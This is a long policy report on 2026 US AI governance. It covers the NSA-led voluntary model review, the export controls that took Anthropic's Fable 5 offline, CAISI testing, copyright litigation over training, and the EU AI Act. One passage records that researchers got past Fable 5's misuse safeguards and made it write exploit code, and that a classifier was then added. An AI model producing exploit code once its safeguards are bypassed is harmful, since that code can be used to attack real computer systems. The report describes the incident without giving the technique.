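President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft required a 90-day review. Trump rejected that draft on 21 May because he feared it could weaken America's lead in AI, The Next Web reported.

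The review covers one danger, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the public may have to wait longer.

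Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that clause limits only the review programme. Departments kept their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

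On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Bloomberg saw a copy, according to News Times (2026), a Nigerian site that carried its report. Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

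Later accounts of the order differ. The Star described a temporary bar on foreign access, while the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* described an order to shut the model down. The primary sources show that Lutnick restricted foreign access and that Anthropic shut both models down to comply. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order covered a Canadian engineer in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

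| 2026 | Licence requirement | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | None | General public | Small group of partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Both models, for all foreign nationals | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Lifted for Mythos 5 at approved organisations | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| From 30 June | None | General public from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

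The controls lasted 18 days. Even after they ended, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

The legal basis was export control law, not the June order. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that they believed he had acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 by sending an "is informed" letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Such a letter lets the department tell one company that a particular item needs a licence, without first publishing a general rule. The regulation they cited concerns technology that could help a foreign military's intelligence services, which matches Bloomberg's description of Lutnick's letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of this kind.

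The House members doubted that the law allowed the department to go this far. They asked for evidence of a military intelligence risk. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that Congress requires before the department controls an emerging technology, whether other models had the same capability, and whether the department had held those models to the same standard.

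### Why the controls began and ended

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

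Anthropic disputed the danger. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all those it tried could write the same exploit code. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it.

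To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5 and allowed approved organisations to use it. He lifted the remaining controls four days later. He explained publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

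Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report significant ways around its safeguards, and provide computing power for government research. Much of this built on work it already did with the government. Still, Anthropic could not easily refuse while its main product was offline, even though the June order had asked developers to offer early access voluntarily.

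OpenAI faced similar pressure without any known export order. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to RANE (2026). OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It would have found it hard to treat a government request as optional two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown.

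### Voluntary testing at the Commerce Department

The government's main testing unit, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the department's standards institute access to major new models before and after release when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

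Gizmodo reported in June that the White House had curbed the centre's work. Its researchers still tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards that month and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports that the centre's director resigned in July. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by 8 November the centre still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research.

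Some of the centre's work continues in public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks in AI models, in October under a partnership with the centre. But not publishing its own results fits poorly with the Ministerial Statement, in which the G20 ministers encourage work on measuring what AI systems can do, because other governments cannot build on results they never see.

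No law establishes the centre, so the White House can easily redirect it. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill that would give the centre a legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The unpublished review framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline, but the White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

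Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models. The exemption would spare smaller developers a delay, and cheaper models are usually less capable, but developers cannot recall open models after release.

Keeping the benchmark classified makes sense, since attackers could learn from it which abilities worry the NSA most. Keeping the review procedure secret is harder to justify, because developers outside the process cannot prepare for a review whose rules they have not seen, and the public cannot tell what happens when a model does badly. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary review could miss important models if their developers declined to take part.

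The framework was still secret when the ministers met at Chapel Hill and remained so in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted then that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain has a direct interest in the answer because its AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. The framework is not known to have been published since.

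### Gold Eagle

The June order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the administration named Gold Eagle. AI models can find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may report the same flaw. The clearinghouse was meant to coordinate the searches, confirm the flaws and get repairs to the organisations that need them most urgently. It does not review AI models or decide when companies may release them.

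The government narrowed the project within weeks. On 14 August the federal cybersecurity agency described it as a way to sort reports and remove duplicates before they enter an existing reporting system, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Critics had questioned the Treasury's authority to coordinate the work and warned that a single store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the project in its 2027 budget. The smaller version was still the plan in early September, but on 30 September companies could lose the legal protection they have when they share such information.

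### The proposed self-regulator

In July the administration began considering a body modelled on FINRA. FINRA writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a proposal for an AI regulator similar to FINRA after technology executives complained that the government's recent interventions were too arbitrary, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in 华尔街见闻's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*. The regulator would vet the safety of AI models and report to the SEC. Gadinis later described a version that would report to a Treasury official, so the design may have changed.

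The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft executive order to create the body circulated inside the administration during the summer and then stalled. Officials were still debating the idea during the Chapel Hill meeting. Trump seemed to reject it on 14 September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He is not known to have signed an order creating the body since.

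The White House has advised Congress not to create a "federal rulemaking body" for AI. The proposed private body would comply with the wording of that advice because it would not be federal, but developers would notice little difference if it could write rules that they had to follow. Gadinis sees a more basic problem in the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, after which, he writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. An AI regulator supervised by a federal official could therefore be only as independent as the president allowed.

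### Commerce and OSTP

The Commerce Department and OSTP, which jointly hosted the Chapel Hill meeting, are among the bodies shaping this policy. Axios reported from the meeting that the two were "jockeying for influence" over AI policy. Commerce controls the testing centre and the bureau that enforces export controls. OSTP advises the president and has no comparable powers, and one unnamed source dismissed it as a group of "thinkers".

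The examples of friction at the meeting were fairly minor. Officials had planned to avoid the subject of data centres, which was sensitive before the midterm elections, but Kratsios raised it with Elon Musk. One source said Musk would have come in person if the hosts had coordinated better, but another disputed this. Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team." A White House spokesperson called the report "fake news" and said the president's team was working closely together.

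The anonymous sources may have held grudges, and any White House would have denied their claims. The division of powers is easier to verify than either account, and it matters more to other governments. Kratsios presented the Carolina Principles, but Lutnick signed the letter that took Fable 5 offline. Kratsios's speech therefore told other governments little about how Washington would treat the next powerful model.

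### State laws, Congress and the midterms

US developers also face state laws written specifically for AI. Since January, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York has passed laws on frontier models too. California registered outside inspectors in September, but Gadinis points out that they have no common written standard for their inspections.

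The Trump administration has tried to override some of these laws. In December 2025 the president signed an order on a national AI policy framework, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs the courts or Congress. A bipartisan draft bill in early June would have temporarily overridden certain state laws and created a federal system. The order Trump signed that week did not mention overriding state laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

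Before the elections, members of both parties in Congress also proposed stricter, binding federal rules. Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary review with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would require companies to be able to shut their models down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted an office that could block a model's release.

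In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected hearings and subpoenas on AI, which could make the secret framework public. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Bills that the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished will have to be reintroduced.

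### Whether Washington contradicted itself

Critics on the right and the left have accused the administration of licensing AI models while denying it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary approval system, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

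The speeches, at least, seem inconsistent with how the United States oversees its own models. Sacks told the ministers that the United States would oppose an "FDA for AI", but in June two leading US developers could not sell their newest models freely until the government was satisfied. Jensen Huang told reporters that governments should regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm, yet the technique that prompted the controls on Fable 5 had caused no known harm. The White House also wanted other governments not to create AI regulators while it was considering creating one itself.

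The text of the Carolina Principles offers the administration a better defense. Under III.2, governments may make new rules for "novel considerations", and a publicly available model that can break into computers at scale is a strong candidate. A review limited to the most capable models and to one danger would also be narrower than a general licensing law. The export controls did not need that justification, because Lutnick used an existing law and regulator, much as III.1 recommends.

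III.3 weakens this defence, because in it the ministers want companies to have a stable and predictable way to comply. Anthropic learned of its licence requirement in a letter that took effect immediately and gave no details of the concern. Novelty may justify a new rule, but Lutnick imposed a requirement on one company without saying what rule the others should follow. A published framework with the same tests for every developer would fit the Principles much better.

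Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* reports that Lutnick regards the June controls as a one-off. Asked at Chapel Hill whether the administration was taking a heavier hand with AI, he replied, "No, the opposite," and said companies should be free to compete if their models had reasonable guardrails. He may be right that the export controls won't be repeated, but in his letter of 26 June he reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change", and OpenAI's limited release shows that the government could influence a launch without export controls.

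The controls also weakened the US pitch to the other ministers. Kratsios had urged their countries to build their AI capability mainly from American components, yet for 18 days their citizens could not use two of the best American models. Other governments can now cite Washington's example to justify testing frontier models before release, or cite the loss of access as a reason to depend less on American suppliers.

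## Copyright and the training of AI models

At Chapel Hill in September, the Trump administration argued that companies should have wide access to material for training AI models, including millions of books, articles and pictures that belong to other people. Howard Lutnick asked the other governments to embrace fair use, the US doctrine that allows some uses of protected works without permission, and fair dealing, its narrower counterpart in several other countries. The ministers' agreed text names neither doctrine and leaves the matter to each member. The copyright language is in the Ministerial Statement, not in the Carolina Principles.

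### Why training may need permission

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy a work, so anyone else needs permission unless the law makes an exception. Training involves copying at more than one step. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a developer first collects and stores a vast amount of text. It then copies the works again and converts them into numbers that represent the meanings of words and their relationships. The model learns from these numbers to predict what comes next. The finished model then answers users' questions.

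A developer can break the law at one stage and not at another. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, a US judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a general library from pirated copies was not. The parties then settled (Contreras 2026).

Copyright protects an author's expression, not facts or ideas. Developers argue that a model learns how language works and does not need the expression as such. Copyright owners reply that developers had to copy whole works to train the model, and that some of the expression stays in it. A German court agreed that song lyrics had stayed in the models, finding them "reproducibly included in the models", according to *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), a survey by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits.

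### What Lutnick asked for

Lutnick addressed the ministers on 2 September, and the same blog transcribed part of his speech in *Lutnick urges G20 countries to allow AI training for innovation* (2026). He said that protecting intellectual property and promoting AI were not competing goals, though doing both was "the tricky part". He urged governments to "make sure we embrace fair use, fair dealing", which he called important tools for balancing the interests of creators and innovators. He immediately qualified this by saying that how the doctrines apply to AI would depend on "the facts and circumstances that you each address in your own economies".

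CTV News' *US urges G20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work*, a Reuters report, said Lutnick told the officials that they should let AI companies train on creators' work while finding a way to "protect artists", and that he gave no specifics. The transcribed passages contain no such direct request, but the report is a fair account of what he wanted, since he also asked for rules that protect creators without "the barriers that prevent the next generation of innovators".

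Most G20 members have neither fair use nor fair dealing. Fair use is open-ended, so an American court can excuse a use that legislators did not anticipate. Fair dealing, which Britain, Canada, Australia and India have, covers only the purposes listed in a statute, such as criticism or news reporting. The EU, Japan and Brazil rely on specific exceptions. If Brazil took Lutnick's words literally, it would adopt a foreign doctrine, although one new exception could also permit AI training.

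### The Justice Department's brief for OpenAI

The day before Lutnick's speech, the Justice Department asked a federal court in New York to hold that training AI models on written works is fair use. CTV News dates the brief to 2 September, but the court's stamp and IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) both give 1 September. The brief concerns The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, and the department wrote that its arguments apply equally to the related cases from other newspapers, book authors and publishers. The US government is not a party to the lawsuit, but a statute lets it tell any court about its interests. Judge Sidney Stein does not have to accept the department's arguments.

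US courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The Department of Justice relied mostly on purpose and market effect. A newspaper publishes an article for people to read, whereas OpenAI copies it so that a model can learn statistical patterns, a purpose the department called "exceedingly transformative". The public never sees the training copy, so nobody can read it instead of the newspaper. The department conceded that a chatbot's answers may raise other legal questions if they reproduce articles, and asked the court to judge those answers separately.

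The Justice Department objected mainly to a theory called market dilution. In a 2025 case against Meta, Judge Chhabria reasoned that models could "flood the market with competing works" and so harm authors even if no single output copied anybody's book. Under that theory, developers would generally have to pay for training material. Meta still won, because the authors suing it had barely argued the point. The Justice Department called the judge's reasoning "deeply flawed" and cited Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argued that, by the judge's logic, Didion would have owed Hemingway something for everything she later published.

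The example is good evidence that learning from a writer is not theft. But because Didion could not write a thousand books a day, it does not address scale, which was the judge's whole concern. The administration accepted that scale can create a new problem when Kratsios applied the idea to delivery drones at Chapel Hill.

The department also argued that if developers had to buy licences, only the largest technology companies might be able to afford training, and most of the money would go to old media companies with big archives. It said American developers would also be at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. It took no position on whether licensing on such a scale would be feasible.

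In May 2025 the US Copyright Office had taken the opposite view, appearing to endorse a theory similar to market dilution. The Justice Department told the court that it did not have to defer to this view, and noted that the head of the office was contesting her removal.

### What the courts have done since

On 4 September, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in the chatbot's answers across 20 million chat logs, or about one for every 830,000. The publishers counted 10.8 million articles copied to build the chatbot. If Stein treats training and answers as separate uses, as the Justice Department wants, the rarity of copied answers cannot by itself settle whether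 the training was lawful.

The judge had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The last written replies were due on 6 November under the timetable in *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), which gives no hearing date.

In another case, an appeals court in Philadelphia moved faster, ruling on 29 September against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a rival search engine. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. A contractor for Ross used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions in about 25,000 training memos, and the trial judge found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The appeals court agreed that this was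 not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross had drawn the court's attention to the Justice Department's brief, and Thomson Reuters had replied that the brief did not help Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

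The ruling doesn't bind Stein, whose court is in a different circuit. Ross's product also generated no text and only returned passages from judgments that anyone may copy. Still, four weeks after Lutnick recommended fair use to the world as a tool for AI, an American appeals court had rejected an AI developer's fair use defense.

### Pillar 4, clause by clause

The Ministerial Statement covers intellectual property in its fourth pillar, which has four paragraphs. The Carolina Principles contain nothing comparable. They mention intellectual property as a limit on sharing the results of abandoned research, which is unrelated to whether a company may train a model on a novel.

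In the first paragraph, the G20 ministers recognise that intellectual property rules can help inventors and the creators and owners of works while leaving room for companies to develop AI. They take no position on whether any country's rules do both. They also recognise the importance of "continuing to study" how existing frameworks apply to AI, although the Justice Department had told a court the day before that the answer was already clear.

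The second paragraph is mainly about invention. The ministers encourage helping developing countries build and run intellectual property systems. They add that law and policy "should continue to closely accompany the role of AI in innovation", which is so broad that almost any policy seems compatible with it.

In the third paragraph, the ministers acknowledge copyright's "essential role" and the "complex legal and policy questions" that AI raises. In the most important sentence, they recognise that certain legal doctrines have helped to balance the interests of creators and innovators, giving as examples "prior and express consent" and copyright's "limitations and exceptions".

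A consent rule requires developers to get the copyright owner's permission before using a work for training, while an exception lets them use it without asking. The ministers named both, and so endorsed neither. The consent they describe must be "prior and express", which is stricter than the EU's present rule, under which developers may proceed if the owner has not objected.

The rest of the sentence weakens it further. It says, in the past tense, that the doctrines "have played" their role, and only "in some members' jurisdictions". The pillar never mentions training, and it leaves how the doctrines apply to AI to each member's "established legal processes", which could mean a court, a parliament or a ministry.

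Lutnick's speech follows this sentence closely. He also spoke of balancing "the interests of creators and innovators" and of complex questions across jurisdictions, but he said "fair use, fair dealing" where the ministers wrote of consent and exceptions. An American draft may have named the two doctrines and other governments may have had them replaced, but no published draft confirms this. Lutnick may instead have reworded the agreed text to his liking.

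In the last paragraph, the ministers recognise the importance of enforcing intellectual property rules, of "ensuring fair and appropriate remuneration" and of remedies against misappropriation. They do not specify who should pay whom, or for what, and they add "in accordance with applicable legal frameworks". Where a court holds that training is fair use, the law requires no remuneration. The paragraph's references to trade secrets may help American companies in the separate dispute over rivals that train on their models' outputs.

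The ministers did not endorse fair use for training, since they neither named it nor wrote that developers may train without permission or payment. A government could cite Pillar 4 whether it required a licence for every article or allowed all training for free. Washington obtained less than Lutnick had asked for, but it did get a text in which 20 members recognise exceptions as legitimate and none calls unlicensed training wrong.

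### The rules in six jurisdictions

The members' laws and proposals differ on whether an owner can refuse and on whether a developer has to pay.

| | Law or proposal | Can the owner refuse? | Must the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use, which courts decide case by case | Not where the use is fair | Not where the use is fair |
| EU | Exception for text and data mining, in force | Yes, by opting out | Only for a licence after an opt-out |
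| Japan | Broad exception for data analysis, in force | Usually not | Usually not |
| Britain | Exception for non-commercial research only | Yes, for commercial training in Britain | By agreement |
| India | Compulsory licence, proposed in December 2025 | No | Yes, at a rate set centrally |
| Brazil | Bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 | Yes | Yes, for commercial systems |

Japan has the most permissive statute. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let both companies and researchers copy works for data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy what the works express. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Official guidance from 2024 gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A Japanese newspaper that sells its archive as such a database is therefore in a stronger position than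 one that only objects to copying.

In 2024 Britain proposed a copyright exception for AI training that would let rights holders opt out. Musicians and writers protested, and the government has since stopped describing it as its preferred option. National rules on training also have limited reach, because developers can train in other countries. Getty Images dropped its British claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.

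In the EU, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining, which covers any automated analysis meant to find patterns. Owners can opt out, and for online material they should do so in a form that software can read. The EU adopted this exception before chatbots were in wide use, and it has been unclear whether it covers training them. A Hamburg appeals court applied the exception to a non-profit organisation's training dataset, according to the blog's map of cases.

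The EU's highest court is considering its first case on generative AI, a lawsuit by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google over the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles and recommended that the court not answer the questions about training. He still said that an exception to copyright generally allows such training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warned that he would sometimes express only a "provisional view" on such hypothetical points. The judges do not have to follow him and have yet to rule.

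Szpunar was stricter about chatbot answers. Gemini fetches news articles from the web as it replies. He considered that this can infringe a publisher's rights in two situations: when the chatbot bypasses an effective barrier such as a paywall, and when its answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Reporting only the facts does not infringe those rights, because they do not cover the news itself.

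The competition scholar Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objected that the opinion depends on 34 premises about the market and gives no source for 18 of them. The most important premise is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google. No competition authority has found that they can, though the European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content since December 2025. A right to opt out is of little use to a newspaper that would lose too much by disappearing from Google's results.

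### One newspaper archive under three systems

Suppose a company copies a million articles from the open part of a newspaper's website to train a general-purpose chatbot. The site carries a machine-readable notice against AI training, and the newspaper already licenses its archive to other developers.

In the United States, the notice would not decide the case. The company would argue that it copied the articles to train a model, not to publish them. The newspaper would reply that the company used articles without paying for them, while others pay. The appeals court that covers New York accepted a similar argument in 1994, when it counted lost licence fees against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. The newspaper's position would be stronger if the chatbot were a news service, since Ross lost for training a direct competitor. The outcome would be uncertain until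 a judge had weighed all four fair use factors, perhaps years after the company released the model.

In the EU, the company would probably need a licence, on whatever terms the newspaper will accept, because the notice opts the newspaper's articles out of the exception. Without the notice, the company could copy the same million articles for free, so a small local paper that had never heard of the opt-out would give up its rights by doing nothing.

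Under the Indian committee's proposal, the notice would have no effect. The company could train on anything it had lawful access to. Once it earned money from the chatbot, it would owe a share of its revenue to a central body, which would distribute the money among rightsholders. The newspaper would be entitled to payment but could not set the price or refuse the use of its work. The company would not have to negotiate with every publisher in the country.

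All three outcomes are consistent with Pillar 4, since each comes from a member's "established legal processes". This creates a difficulty for companies that want to sell one model everywhere. Training a separate model for each country would be too expensive, so they must either satisfy the strictest rule that applies to them or train where the rules are loosest and hope that other countries do not object.

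### What technology companies and rightsholders want

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, addressed this difficulty in May. Its *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the United States keep fair use at home and promote "interoperable" text and data mining rules abroad, to reduce legal fragmentation. This is more practical than Lutnick's appeal because most countries' laws can accommodate a European or Japanese kind of exception but not fair use. The ministers recognised exceptions, as CCIA wanted, but left each member to its own process and so did nothing to make the exceptions alike.

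OpenAI has tried to show that support for fair use extends beyond its own industry. On 30 October it published excerpts from 20 briefs in the New York litigation. According to Rijo, the signatories include the American Council of the Blind, library associations, a venture capital firm, a composer, several authors and the US government. OpenAI chose the excerpts and included none from the newspapers' supporters, so the list is not a representative sample of opinion, but it does show that creators are divided. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Authors Alliance, an authors' group whose brief is among the 20, calls the ruling against Ross a disservice to fair use.

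Other rightsholders want developers to pay. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholder coalition, told Stein that training serves no transformative purpose, that "robust licensing markets" for it already exist, and that a developer's knowing use of pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. The news organisations warned him in October of a world in which technology companies could freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

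The two sides disagree about whether licensing can work. The law professor Matthew Sag, whose brief OpenAI also quoted, broadly supports the Justice Department's position. He accepts that a market is developing for some concentrated, high-value collections, such as the discussion site Reddit, but maintains that there will never be one for the trillions of words and word fragments that a leading model needs. He and the Copyright Alliance could both be right, because a newspaper archive has one owner who can sign a contract, while the rest of the web has millions of owners, many of whom nobody could find. Whether a court sees a working market will therefore depend on whether it looks at newspapers or the whole training set, and a rule that suits The New York Times may be a poor one for everything else.

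In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag had earlier advised OSTP that if American courts rejected fair use for training, the government "must be ready to act". Pillar 4 would not prevent Congress from legislating, because an act of Congress is also an established legal process.

There is more agreement about chatbots that look things up. On 29 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief in support of neither side. It thinks training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Szpunar made much the same distinction five days later under a different law. The second practice may matter more to newspapers, because a reader who gets today's article from a chatbot has no reason to visit the site.

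## The European Union: endorsement alongside the AI Act

The European Union accepted a text that favours sector-specific rules while enforcing the best-known cross-sector AI law. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, two years before the Chapel Hill meeting, and covers companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based. US officials often cite it as a model to avoid. In September 2025 Kratsios said the Act was "not at all the way the U.S. is approaching this" and that the White House wanted a "use-case and sector-specific" framework, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025).

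The EU could endorse the Carolina Principles a year later partly because their wording is flexible. The AI Act also relies on sector regulators more than its American critics tend to admit.

### How the Act works

The Act sets stricter rules for AI uses that could do more harm, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. It also bans a short list of uses. For example, employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet.

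High-risk systems, the tier below the banned uses, come in two groups. The first is AI in products that already need an independent safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Developers of both must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. They must also show that a system complies before they sell it, though most developers in the second group may do the assessment themselves. The Act sets few or no requirements for most other AI, such as spam filters.

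Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Anthropic later used in its proposal to Congress.

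| Part of the Act | Main supervisor | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | National authorities | Since February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | National authorities | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Usually the product's existing authority | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

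The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and restrict or recall them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act.

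These are strong powers for a small staff. The unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*.

### The 2026 delay

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU agreed in May to postpone them. FoxxeLabs' *Trump Administration Proposes Federal AI Framework While EU Delays AI Act Implementation* reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, chose December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products. The Council also tightened the law by adding bans on AI-generated child abuse material and on intimate images made without consent.

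The delay came from the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital rules. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that developers would use to show compliance were late. At a June event summarised in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026), a speaker named Dunne saw the package as a sign that Brussels was adapting, though the summary adds that the package "sits uneasily with careful regulatory analysis".

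On 2 December the EU was considering looser AI rules, according to Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026). The title suggests that loosening them further could be unpopular.

### The phrases that protect the EU's position

In III.2, the G20 ministers aimed to focus "any new regulation" on gaps. In III.3, they said governments should rely on existing legal frameworks "where possible". The AI Act was already law in September 2026, so it counts as an existing framework rather than new regulation, and the Principles, read literally, support enforcing it.

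Point III.1 is more awkward for the EU because it states a preference for existing frameworks that are "sector-specific", which the Act as a whole is not. But the ministers added "where appropriate", and in the preamble they recognised each member's "respective legal frameworks" and freedom to make its own policy. The Ministerial Statement also uses the phrase "sector-specific, risk-based approaches", which combines Washington's term for its own policy with the EU's term for the AI Act, so each side could recognise its approach in the text.

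A government could use these phrases to excuse almost any law. A harder test is to ask which of the Act's duties would fill a gap in existing law if the EU were proposing it today.

### Which duties fill a gap

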